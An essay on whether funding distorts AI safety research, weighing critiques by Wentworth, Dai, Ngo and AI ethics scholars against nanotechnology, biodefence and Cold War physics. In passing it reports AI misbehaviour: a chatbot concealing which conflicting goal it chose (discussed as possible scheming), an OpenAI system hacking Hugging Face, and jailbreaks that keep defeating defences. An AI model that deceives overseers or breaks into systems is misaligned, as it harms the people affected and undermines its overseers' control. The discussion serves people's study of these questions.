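Wentworth says at the start that he mostly takes the existence of streetlighting as given, and he refers readers who disagree to other essays. He also grants that under his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. The post therefore explains a harm without trying to show that it exists, and his critics focused on that omission. A reviewer on the post's page wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting "is actually correct prioritization by tractability". In the renewal example, this reviewer thinks *V* is below 6 for many problems.

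Leo Gao, an AI researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. Gao compared this to AI capabilities research, and estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference contribute nothing towards AGI, yet capabilities have advanced alarmingly fast. Work that advances a hard problem may also not appear to address it. For years some language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, but bigger networks later outperformed the methods that tried to model meaning directly.

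Wentworth answered that the problem is that weak work attracts the most followers, not that there is so much of it. He proposed testing whether research will last by asking if the result would still matter once the rest of the problem has been solved and several other things have changed unpredictably. Gao pointed out that popularity had been a poor guide in capabilities research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost no one noticed when the paper showing how performance improves with scale appeared.

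I don't think the comparison settles it, because capabilities researchers had something that alignment researchers lack.

Researchers could see from its scores when a bigger network worked, so sceptics eventually had to concede. Hard problems in alignment have no agreed measure of progress, so good work on them could go unrecognised for much longer, and bad work could keep its followers.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because it is about how much time the field has. Wentworth conceded that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. A commenter who shares many of his worries went further and said that the field would eventually solve the real problems despite its streetlighting, but much too late. Someone who accepts Wentworth's whole description of the field but expects dangerous AI to take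 several decades could reasonably leave the current mix of research as it is.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth held up as a model. Oldenziel nevertheless thought it silly to dismiss mainstream alignment work wholesale, and argued that demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. A commenter in the same discussion agreed that practical research is valuable but said that an additional researcher would now contribute more by working on theory, because far fewer people do. This position is easier to defend than Wentworth's because it requires only that theory gets too little attention, not that practical work is useless. It does assume that funders can find theorists good enough to be worth hiring.

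### Legible problems and the date of deployment

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks that solving the easier problems can do harm. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see that it matters and can tell whether anyone has solved it. These leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, while a legible problem remains unsolved. They may well deploy one while an illegible problem remains unsolved, because they don't understand the problem or have never noticed it.

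Suppose that, with the current number of researchers, the legible problems will take ten years to solve and the illegible ones nine. Leaders deploy only once the legible problems are solved, so they deploy in year ten, with both kinds solved. If more researchers join the legible side and finish in seven years, leaders deploy in year seven, two years before the illegible problems are solved. The added research makes the outcome worse even though it succeeds, which is why Dai gives work on highly legible problems a "low or even negative expected value" for preventing existential catastrophe, much like work on capabilities.

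If leaders will deploy in year five regardless, the result reverses. The extra researchers can't bring the date forward, and their work leaves fewer legible problems unsolved by then.

The argument therefore depends on whether leaders wait. One commenter called this the halt assumption and doubted it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to push companies into deploying even if clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. On the other side, Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) credits Anthropic with choosing not to release Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That restraint was unusual enough for Ngo to single out, and Anthropic still joined the race afterwards.

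Dai answered that the argument still holds for problems that do delay deployment. For most companies, these include an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons or announces that it wants to exterminate people. But much safety research deals with problems that would never delay a launch, and Dai's argument gives no reason to expect harm from that research.

The argument was prompted by news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field but felt uneasy about the move. A commenter replied that Anthropic would hardly delay a model because its specification, the document that describes how it should behave, was mediocre. On this view, if Carlsmith improves the specification, he makes dangerous AI somewhat less dangerous without changing when it arrives.

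Research on a legible problem can even delay deployment, depending on what the researchers find. For example, when attackers keep defeating every defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), the published failures are an argument for caution.

Dai compares problems that are equally tractable, but legibility and tractability tend to rise together. Once researchers can reproduce a failure in the laboratory, they can show it to an executive and test remedies for it. The best time to work on a problem may therefore be soon after it becomes legible. Paul Christiano, who helped develop human-feedback training, has made a related argument that aligning current models builds knowledge needed for the less legible problem of supervising much more capable ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are problems even less legible than that one.

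People also disagree about which problems are legible, and to whom. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that humans could lose control of their societies as AI takes over economic and political roles, without any system rebelling. Some experts find the idea obvious, and others think it stops being a problem once AI is aligned. Many researchers who work on what Dai would call legible problems believe that executives and politicians don't yet understand those problems at all. These researchers may agree with Dai about strategy and disagree only about how much leaders understand.

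Dai recommends making illegible problems legible, which would be almost as good as solving them because leaders would then wait for solutions. This advice is awkward for funders because Dai expects problems that leaders can't understand to be obscure to funders too. That helps explain why the problems are neglected, but it also means that a funder can't easily tell a deep proposal from a confused one. Dai at first gave no examples, reasoning that most readers would dismiss them as unreal, but later published a list. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason.

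On balance, Dai has identified a real risk, but it applies to the fairly small class of problems that would otherwise stop a launch. The argument is weak as a general case against legible research, because companies have so far deployed AI systems with plenty of legible problems unsolved.

### Work that companies would pay for anyway

Another complaint, from within effective altruism, is about donors' money. Many research programmes start from the dangers of superintelligent AI and then test their ideas on today's language models. Critics call the failure in this step the projection problem and describe two versions of it.

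One problem is how results are interpreted. A researcher gives a chatbot two conflicting goals, the chatbot picks one and hides that it did so, and the researcher reports early signs of scheming. The critics prefer to call this a failure to align, because developers trained a system and it didn't do what they wanted. That can happen without the system having any intention of its own. They compare inferring scheming from this behavior to predicting that future AI will be deeply spiritual because chatbots sometimes write about universal oneness.

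This objection was stronger when models did alarming things only in scenarios that researchers had built for them. An OpenAI system has since hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which can't be attributed to a leading prompt in an experiment. The incident doesn't show that the system had lasting goals, so the distinction between intent and failure still holds. But it makes tests of current models look more relevant to serious danger than the critics allowed. Researchers can also design experiments that address the objection. Gao, for example, favours looking for the demonstration of deception that needs the least prompting, which would show how much of the behaviour came from the researcher.

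The other version of the argument concerns what donors get for their money. A team sets out to work on superintelligence and ends up evaluating, monitoring and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) products that companies already sell. Because the team still describes its work the same way, a funder who reads only the description won't notice the change. The work may be good, but companies have to do much of it anyway to keep their customers. The critics compare this to donors who fear rogue self-driving cars and pay to make today's self-driving cars safer. The main result would be that people buy them sooner.

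How much a grant adds to total spending depends on how companies respond. Suppose a company would spend $10 million on monitoring its AI agents, and a donor gives a nonprofit $4 million to produce equivalent tools. If the company then cuts its own budget by $4 million, total spending is still $10 million and the donor has only saved the company money. If it cuts by $1 million, total spending rises by $3 million, to $13 million. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to what companies do.

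Even a large cut wouldn't make the grant worthless. The nonprofit can publish its tools, which helps companies that would never have paid for them, although it may also let several companies cut their budgets at once. The grant may get the work done a year earlier. An outside team may also do the work differently, since a company can be tempted to train away the visible signs of a problem without fixing it. METR refuses to take money from AI companies, which only makes sense if independent testing is different from testing that the company buys.

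Even on one version of the complaint, donors who funded research relevant to existential risk were probably not replacing much company spending in the past, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do it. The Hugging Face incident gave companies a stronger reason to invest in safety and security. On this account, the risk is mostly that funders will start paying for work companies would fund anyway, now with budgets several times larger. The account is little evidence about whether funders distorted the field before.

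The same author also argues that small public failures alert governments to danger, so research that prevents them may also prevent the regulation they would have prompted. Like Dai's argument, this requires confidence about how leaders will react. It also means accepting real damage now in the hope of a political response later. The author applies the argument only to AI that is too weak to take over, and nobody knows precisely where that limit is.

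### Ngo's history of the alignment companies

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and now works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. *What just happened?*, part of a series on the field's past decade, argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI capabilities that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. Ngo blames what he calls pragmatic alignment, a culture in which people accepted almost any argument that a project would help AI go well and rarely challenged people who misused such arguments.

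The evidence comes from three companies. At OpenAI, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving had each proposed ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too complex to check directly. But their practical work went into human-feedback training, and Ngo thinks a far-sighted developer interested only in capabilities would have done most of it the same way. Their colleague John Schulman led WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman giving reasons to think of it as alignment research, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project, and ChatGPT later reused much of its code.

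Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously and in 2020 helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose language assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic's researchers were building an assistant so that they would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer.

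Some of these people clearly redirected their work, from theories of supervision to engineering language models. WebGPT sounds more like relabeling, if Ngo remembers the justification correctly and the team would have built the same thing without it. Money was only one attraction. Ngo says prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

According to Ngo, in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small nonprofit that had done most to start the field. One of the funder's staff explained at the time that MIRI's theoretical work had not gained much support among AI researchers. Ngo finds this absurd, because most of those researchers didn't yet take the danger seriously. The funder was clearly relying on outsiders' approval to judge work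 that it found hard to judge directly, though whether that was a mistake depends on how good the theory was.

Researchers who sped up AI often defended their work by arguing that holding back would create an overhang, in which unused computing power and easy improvements pile up and later cause a sudden, more dangerous burst of progress. Ngo replies that everyone who used this argument assumed some other bottleneck would keep progress slow. One person accelerated algorithms, another investment and another public awareness, until no bottleneck was left. This is a good objection to the arguments taken together, though any one of them might have been sound when it was first made.

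Ngo complains that the field planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did something close to the opposite, and has held nobody responsible. He isn't confident, however, that faster progress has been bad for the world.

Dai objected that this history is too favorable to MIRI. For years MIRI planned to build a self-improving friendly AI itself, with a small team that might include only one philosopher, and Dai argued that more money in 2016 would have paid for that. Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still alive in 2016 and said that it would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to develop the theory. Dai cited MIRI's stated plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's account of later recruitment for a push towards AGI. This doesn't excuse the companies, but it weakens the idea that a better-funded MIRI is a safe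 standard for judging them.

Another commenter thought capabilities might have been easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to inspire some people to race for it. If so, it is unclear whether any realistic alternative would have produced a better balance. Christiano makes a narrower defence, that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo disputes this, and there is no way to test what would have happened.

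Ngo also treats it as a sign of insincerity that alignment researchers at all three companies first scaled up language models and then added human-feedback training. But the same people may have carried an honest belief from one company to another, since Irving worked at two of them and Anthropic's leaders came from OpenAI.

Ngo's preferred alternative, agent foundations, has its own problems. A long-standing contributor to the subject commented that it has little connection to the AI that companies are now building, and is "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Others asked why a deep theory of intelligence wouldn't speed up capabilities too. Ngo admitted that he still had to address this gap in his argument. He also acknowledged that he has a stake in the outcome, though he pointed out that he dismissed agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety.

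### The complaint from AI ethics

Scholars of AI ethics study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the poor treatment of the workers who label training data. Many of them think the whole debate so far is about the wrong subject. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because of the risk of losing control of civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, responded that such hypothetical risks distract from real ones. They listed exploited workers, data taken without permission, large amounts of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Gebru has also argued that wealthy donors linked to effective altruism used their money to make their idea of AI safety dominant.

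These scholars want the field to give much less attention to AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas Wentworth wants it to give more. They also claim that present harms would have received more attention without the safety money.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against distraction among the public, but the experiments didn't cover research budgets, university posts or regulators' time, where one subject can more easily push out another. Whether donations to prevent extinction take money from other research depends largely on what the donors would have done otherwise.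 They might never have paid for research on biased hiring software, for example.

Ngo makes the opposite complaint. He notes that many of the harms covered in Anthropic's early papers on training a "harmless" assistant were things like gender bias and offensive language. He regards this as political control that entered the field under the name of alignment. An ethics scholar might see the same experiments as a rare case of safety researchers working on a real problem, though probably too narrowly.

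### What each critic compares the field with

The critics all say that money or status has pulled research away from the problems it should address, but they disagree about which problems those are.

| Critic | What the critic compares the field with | What would count against the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | A field that mostly attacks the likely obstacles to aligning AI far more capable than people | Results on easier problems that still hold for much more capable systems |
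| Dai | A world where leaders understand every serious open problem before they deploy | Leaders who deploy on the same date whichever problems are open |
| Critics of the projection problem | What companies would have done without the grant | Companies that keep up their own safety spending when donors pay for similar work |
| Ngo | The field's own plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities | Evidence that capabilities would have advanced as fast without alignment researchers |
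| AI ethics scholars | Research that puts people whom AI already harms first | Budgets and official attention for present harms that held steady as safety money grew |

Critics would judge a $2 million grant to stop chatbots from helping people make biological weapons differently. Wentworth would probably call this an easy problem whose solution does nothing to align superhuman AI. For Dai, it is one of the few problems that can delay a launch, so solving it removes a reason to wait. Critics of the projection problem would expect the company to pay for the work, and Ngo would ask whether the method also improves the product. An ethics scholar might object that the victims are hypothetical. Moving the $2 million to agent foundations would satisfy Wentworth and Ngo, but ethics scholars would object even more.

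## Nanotechnology, biodefence and Cold War physics as earlier cases

Scientists in older fields have also argued about whether money diverted their research, and some of those fields now have budgets, grant lists and decades of results to examine. Nanotechnology, American biodefence and Cold War physics each received large sums under a new label or mission.

### Nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about hypothetical machines that would build objects atom by atom. This idea became known as molecular manufacturing. *Policy Makers' Influence on the Emergence of a New Scientific Discipline* (Battard, 2014) traces the word "nanotechnology" to Norio Taniguchi, who used it in 1974 for work on thin films.

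In 2000 the United States announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, and officials defined the field as controlling matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Under that definition, a chemist who had spent a career making 50-nanometre particles already counted as a nanotechnologist.

Stine Grodal, who studies how new fields and industries form, traced the nanotechnology label in *Field Expansion and Contraction* (2018), using 25 ethnographic observations, 77 interviews and 12,774 articles. Grodal divided the participants into five communities: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs, and service providers such as investors and consultants. Futurists adopted the label first, when it brought almost no funding. A loose definition helped recruit supporters, and as public funding grew, scientists and companies with older projects claimed to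 belong to the field. The field later contracted as some participants insisted on stricter definitions and others dropped the label because it no longer helped them. The number of people who called themselves nanotechnologists in a given year therefore depended on the funding as well as the science.

Grodal and O'Mahony (2017), in *How Does a Grand Challenge Become Displaced?*, studied what happened to the goal of molecular manufacturing between 1986 and 2005. They found that the strategies that won broad support for this goal also helped to replace it with less ambitious ones. The coalition was wide enough to win large budgets, but many of its members had never wanted to build the machines Drexler proposed.

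In a 2004 essay, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, Drexler complained that specialists had attached the word "nanotechnology" to unrelated research, some of it decades old, and that leaders of the funding coalition had then tried to define the field so as to exclude molecular manufacturing. Their reasons were scientific as well as political. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, had argued that the molecular machines Drexler proposed could not work because their fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines would achieve.

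The broad definition saved the public from paying for a failure if Smalley was right, but left an important idea almost unfunded if Drexler was. Grodal and O'Mahony use "displaced" to describe a field's goal, however, and molecular manufacturing had very few researchers to begin with. Its share of the field shrank mostly because so many other people joined.

Companies used the nanotechnology label even more loosely. *Hedging your bets*, by Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, reports that the United States and the European Union raised nanotechnology funding about tenfold in the five years after 2000. It also cites a count by Woolley of 1,682 firms in five nanotechnology directories. Only 298 of those firms could do nanotechnology.

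For their own study, they interviewed 59 executives from 51 firms between 2004 and 2006, and found from public documents that 31 of the firms worked at the 1 to 100 nanometre scale. Just over a third of the executives claimed the label, a quarter rejected it, and almost 40% hedged by using it with some audiences and avoiding it with others. One chief executive, whose firm had been making the same kind of products for 50 years, now called it a nanotechnology company. This was relabeling, but the new label was accurate under the official definition. Another executive said, "We can play the nano card as we see fit." She used her firm's full name, which included "Nano", when she wanted publicity, and its initials when she wanted to avoid the association.

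The nanotechnology label was a poor guide to which firms had the technology. Among executives whose firms had it, 46% claimed the label and the rest hedged or rejected it. Among those whose firms lacked the technology, 25% claimed the label and 46% hedged. Some executives who avoided the label feared that investors would assume their company had no product to sell.

Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between capability and labeling, but this does not show that capability made no difference. Capable firms claimed the label almost twice as often, and with 59 people, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 28% of the time. About two-thirds of the firms came from referrals, so the sample was not random. The interviews do show that executives often chose the label for its effect on an audience.

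Scientists also had to choose how to present themselves. In *Selling science*, Lo (2015) analysed nanotechnology grants that the National Science Foundation awarded between 1976 and 2005. Lo expected applicants to get more money if they placed their work near the field's most popular topics and linked it to several established disciplines, but less if they did too much of either. A project too close to the popular topics looks like everyone else's, and one linked to too many disciplines seems unfocused. The grants fitted this pattern. These choices mattered most for less experienced scientists, and their benefit shrank as the field became established. However, a grant's position in the field can reflect the research itself as well as its wording, so the results don't separate scientists who changed their research from those who only described it differently.

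The usual defence of the nano label is that it brought together people from different disciplines. In *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, the physicist Richard Jones first thought that if the funding disappeared, scientists would relabel their work again and carry on as before. He then decided that two changes would last. Academics had grown used to working across disciplines, and they had come to value making functional devices over testing theories and measuring materials. The change in values would count as redirection, and tallying papers with "nano" in the title could miss it.

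Battard's evidence is less favourable to the label. Battard compared six Irish research teams and found that policymakers had changed laboratories and equipment, but scientists' identities and ways of thinking still followed their old disciplines. Both Jones and Battard could be right, since Jones was describing academic science in general from experience, while Battard looked closely at a few teams.

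Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) think the spread of "nano" through article titles and grant proposals from the early 1990s reflected both opportunism and real advances. New instruments are evidence of the advances. The scanning tunnelling microscope, which IBM researchers invented in 1981, let scientists see individual atoms and later move them. Nobody has measured how much of the growth was renamed work, but the directories and interviews suggest that renaming accounted for a large part of it among companies.

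### American biodefence after 2001

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Congress responded by funding research on germs that terrorists might use. Most of this money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which, like the NCI, is part of the NIH. NIAID's biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.66 billion in 2005.

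By early 2005 many microbiologists thought biodefence was taking money from their own research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised an open letter to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, which 758 scientists signed. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* describes the signatories as having received NIH grants in bacteriology and mycology or helped to award them, so they knew the field well and had a direct interest in its budget.

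Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005), in *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*, described a "massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from other microbiology. They compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with grants from 2001 to January 2005. NIAID objected that the later period was eight months shorter, which is easy to correct by working out the number of grants per year:

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
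|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes on the list of likely bioweapons | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microbes outside biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Disease-causing microbes outside biodefence | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

The correction shrinks the declines but leaves them substantial.

NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) raised a more serious problem, which was that the signatories had counted only grants reviewed by four NIH committees. In 2000, 21 committees were reviewing NIAID's grants on bacterial physiology, and by 2004 there were 30. A bacteriologist whose application went to a new committee would disappear from the count while keeping the grant. NIAID added that the database behind the signatories' letter was built for looking up projects, and that a word such as "plague" appears in many abstracts of grants unrelated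 to the plague bacterium.

NIAID's own figures cover all its research project grants:

| | 2000 | 2003 | 2005 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-biodefence grants | 3,168 | 3,478 | 3,280 |
| Biodefence grants | 82 | 491 | 887 |
| Non-biodefence share of grants | 97% | 88% | 79% |
| Money for non-biodefence grants | $1.16 billion | $1.48 billion | $1.62 billion |

Over the whole five years, other research was diluted. Its share of grants fell from 97% to 79%, although its number of grants and its funding both rose. After 2003, the number of these grants fell by 198, or about 6%. NIAID attributed this drop to the rising cost of each grant when its budget had almost stopped growing.

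Most of the NIH received no biodefence money, so it is a useful comparison for NIAID. From 2000 to 2005, NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by 52%, while that of the NIH as a whole grew by 50%. If biodefence had taken money from NIAID's other work, funding for that work should have grown more slowly than the rest of the NIH's. Congress had also just finished doubling the NIH's budget, and the tighter funding that followed hurt scientists everywhere. Miller noted in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that the 77 NIH researchers who protested that March avoided blaming biodefence.

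These totals, however, are too broad to answer the letter's main complaint. NIAID's non-biodefence budget includes AIDS and immunology, so it could grow while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID reported that bacterial physiology grants rose sharply when all the committees were included, but it attributed the rise to biodefence money, so the total evidently includes biodefence grants. It also listed large increases for particular diseases, such as 270% for *Salmonella* and 105% for tuberculosis. None of these figures covers the model microbes that biologists study to learn how cells work, where the letter had reported the steepest fall. Neither side gave the number of non-biodefence bacterial physiology grants across all committees, which would have settled the matter.

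Relabeling confused both sets of figures. Before 2003, NIAID had paid for anthrax and plague research out of general microbiology funds. It then moved many of these studies to the biodefence budget, which freed the general funds for other grants. The biodefence list covered more than 50 organisms, including influenza and drug-resistant tuberculosis. A scientist could therefore move from a non-biodefence grant to a biodefence one without changing any experiments, and would count as a loss to non-biodefence research and a gain to biodefence. Biodefence also overlapped with other work in the wider federal budget. Sell and Watson (2013) found that 88% of the civilian biodefence budget proposed for 2014 was for programmes that also had other goals.

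Biodefence did take some money directly from other research. The White House budget office told NIAID to pay for 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, and Congress withdrew the $250 million meant for them. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called the result "an unfunded mandate". *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that NIAID spread a revised bill of $233 million over two years. Half of the first year's share came from AIDS and other non-biodefence research, and NIAID cut six months off the grants it funded in 2003. If the bill was split evenly between the two years, other research lost about $58 million, or 2.4% of its 2003 budget. NIAID said in 2005 that biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources", which is hard to reconcile with these cuts. But the sum was far too small to explain the declines described in the letter.

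NIAID's best argument was that the government had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion on biodefence. If the NIH had turned the money down, it would have gone to another agency, such as the Defense Department, and academic microbiologists might have received none of it. That is probably true, but researchers who worked on biodefence still had less time for other research.

NIAID acknowledged that experienced researchers were moving into biodefence and welcomed it. Its success rates imply that it received about 1,220 biodefence applications in 2004, roughly a quarter of its total, in an area that had 95 grants three years earlier. Some of those applicants must have been doing similar work already, and others were new to science, but many had probably redirected their research. Success rates were similar, at 25.9% for biodefence and 23.5% for everything else. This could mean that the money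 gave scientists little reason to switch, or that they kept switching until biodefence grants were no longer much easier to win.

*Pathogen Security* reviews a study by Dias and colleagues of research on anthrax and Ebola, which found that the number of papers rose after 2002 and new authors arrived. Authors also entered and left the field faster than before. This did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*, which the study used for comparison because the security rules did not cover it. Funding grew much faster than the number of papers. *Pathogen Security* reports that anthrax papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3, while *Klebsiella* papers per million dollars fell from 26 to 17. Security rules and expensive laboratories account for part of the difference, as does vaccine development, which costs a lot for each paper it produces. Even so, measuring the new research by its budget would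 have greatly overestimated it.

Alfred Sommer, then dean of the public health school at Johns Hopkins, had predicted this. He told Birmingham that the money would "draw lots of folks to the party", that many would contribute little, and that some bright people would make a career of it.

Whether biodefence distorted microbiology depends on what the research was meant to achieve. The signatories wanted research to follow the burden of disease, and anthrax makes very few Americans ill. Congress wanted protection from an attack, and for that purpose a rare germ can matter more than a common one. Even by the signatories' standard, the figures show clear dilution across NIAID but only a small documented diversion of money. A larger displacement of basic bacteriology is plausible but unproven.

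### Cold War physics

Physicists' funders changed even more abruptly. Before the Second World War, American university physics depended mainly on universities, foundations and companies. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, supplied nearly all the federal money for physical science on campuses.

The historian Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military money changed the nature of physics as well as its size, by turning physicists towards techniques and devices and altering their idea of what counted as good work. He thought the military was using physicists, who were fooling themselves when they believed they were using it to pay for research they would have chosen anyway.

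His main case was the research that led to the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves, and then to the laser. Physicists had learned to build radar during the war, and afterwards they had the skills and surplus equipment to study how molecules absorb microwaves. The armed services paid for this research because they wanted shorter wavelengths for radar and communications. Charles Townes, who built the first maser with colleagues at Columbia University in 1954, worked in a laboratory that the services funded and chaired a Navy committee on millimetre waves. The physicists built new equipment and asked new questions, so none of this was relabeling.

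Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that calling physics distorted requires an undistorted physics to compare it with, and there has never been one. Foundations and industry had shaped the discipline before the war, and other patrons would have shaped it afterwards if the military had not. Many physicists believed in the national security mission and helped to design it, so Kevles rejected the idea that the military had seduced them away from their true calling. The armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission also paid for particle physics and other research with no obvious military use, partly to keep good physicists available in case of another war.

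Kevles is right about the word "distorted", but his point doesn't refute Forman's evidence. A historian doesn't need to know what an ideal physics would look like to show that physicists moved towards devices. But Forman can't show how much of that movement the money caused. The war had taught a generation of physicists to build electronics, and some would have gone on doing so whoever funded them.

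Forman's contrast between gadgets and fundamental physics is too sharp. Joan Bromberg found in a 2006 study of quantum optics that physicists of the period moved readily between building devices and asking basic questions about light. The laser, for example, gave theorists such as Roy Glauber a reason to work out a full quantum description of light, for which Glauber later won a Nobel Prize.

One fundamental subject, the meaning of quantum mechanics, does seem to have suffered. The historian David Kaiser compared lecture notes from American courses in the 1950s and found that teachers with large classes spent much less time on it than teachers with small ones. Classes had grown because the government wanted more physicists. Since 100 calculations are easier to mark than 100 essays, students could stop learning the subject without anyone disapproving of it.

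In 1964 John Bell, who worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics as a sideline to particle physics, showed that experiments could test part of the subject. John Clauser ran one of the first such tests in 1972, then struggled to find a permanent academic post, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2022. This example is weak evidence that a field has neglected its hardest problem, because it is chosen with hindsight and most unfashionable questions never lead to comparable results. Few American physicists had worked on the foundations before the Second World War either, so the subject probably became a smaller share of physics because the discipline grew very fast.

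### What to expect when a label attracts money

Relabeling is likely to be most common among people whose work is already close to the new field, because they can easily adopt the label. Some of the growth in papers, grants or companies with "safety" in their descriptions should therefore be old work under a new name. Counts based on the label should also miss some safety work. A quarter of the nanotechnology executives avoided that label while it was still bringing in money, and some AI groups will avoid "safety" where it puts off a government or a customer. Some institutes have already dropped the word.

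New funding should usually reduce existing research's share of a field's budget before it reduces the amount spent on that research. NIAID's budgets outside biodefence kept growing because Congress had added to the total, and philanthropists have been adding to AI safety's total in the same way. The greater danger to work on hard problems would then be a shortage of researchers. If only a few dozen people can do useful theoretical work, a well-paid job in testing might draw one of them away even while the theory budget is rising.

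The people who first used a label can also lose control of it. This happened to AI safety's early theorists, as it did to Drexler. They had a particular danger in mind, and later entrants brought broader definitions. The resemblance is not evidence of whether the theorists are right.

The comparison with AI safety is weak in at least two ways. Relabeling may be easier in AI safety than in nanotechnology, and harder to detect, because no instrument can measure whether a paper makes AI safer, whereas a microscope can show whether a particle is smaller than 100 nanometres. Microbiology also had thousands of grants before 2001 that biodefence could have displaced. AI safety had only a handful of small groups before its funding grew, so many of the people it attracted must have come from other fields, and any research displaced as a result may have been in those fields.

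Of the three cases, Cold War physics is the closest to research inside AI companies, because the funder also wants to use the results. But most of the physicists Forman studied stayed at universities, where they could publish and look for another funder. Safety researchers at an AI company work directly for the funder, which can move them to a different project within weeks. NIAID's grants ran for four or five years, long enough for a decline to appear in annual tables, whereas a safety topic could gain and lose most of its researchers between two such tables.

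## Measurements of how far money moves scientists

Nanotechnologists, microbiologists and Cold War physicists all responded to money, but their histories don't show how much it took to get one scientist to change research topics, or how different the new topic was from the old one. Economists have tried to measure both, mostly in biomedicine, where the NIH keeps good records of who applied for which grant.

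### The price of a small change of topic

Most scientists who apply to the NIH propose a project of their own choosing. The agency also publishes calls for research on topics it selects, with money set aside for each. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how strongly scientists respond to the money these calls offer and to how close the topic is to their earlier work. Together, the two estimates show how much extra money makes up for a less familiar topic.

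Myers measured closeness with a formula that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. The formula treats a text as a mixture of topics. The weight of topic *j* in text *x* is λ(*j*,*x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*)), where λ rises with the number of times the text mentions the topic and *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. To compare two texts, you multiply their weights for each topic and add up the results to get a similarity score. Rare topics count more, so if dengue comes up in one document in 10,000 and protein in one in 100, and two texts mention both equally often, dengue adds 100 times as much to their score as protein does.

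Myers measured how close each funding call was to the earlier papers of about 140,000 scientists who might have applied. Of the 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, about 11,000 led to an application, or 5.5 in every 10,000. In one version of the analysis, the chance of an application rose by 17.5 in 10,000 when the call was one standard deviation closer to the scientist's recent papers, and by 4.1 in 10,000 when it offered one standard deviation more money.

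Those figures control for competition. Larger budgets attract more applicants, which can make money look less attractive to scientists than it is. Myers predicted each scientist's chance of applying, summed these to estimate how many competitors a scientist would expect, and held that number constant. Without this step, the estimated effect of money was only 2.4 in 10,000.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a funding call had an effect about 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile of closeness. The calls mostly drew scientists who already worked on similar topics.

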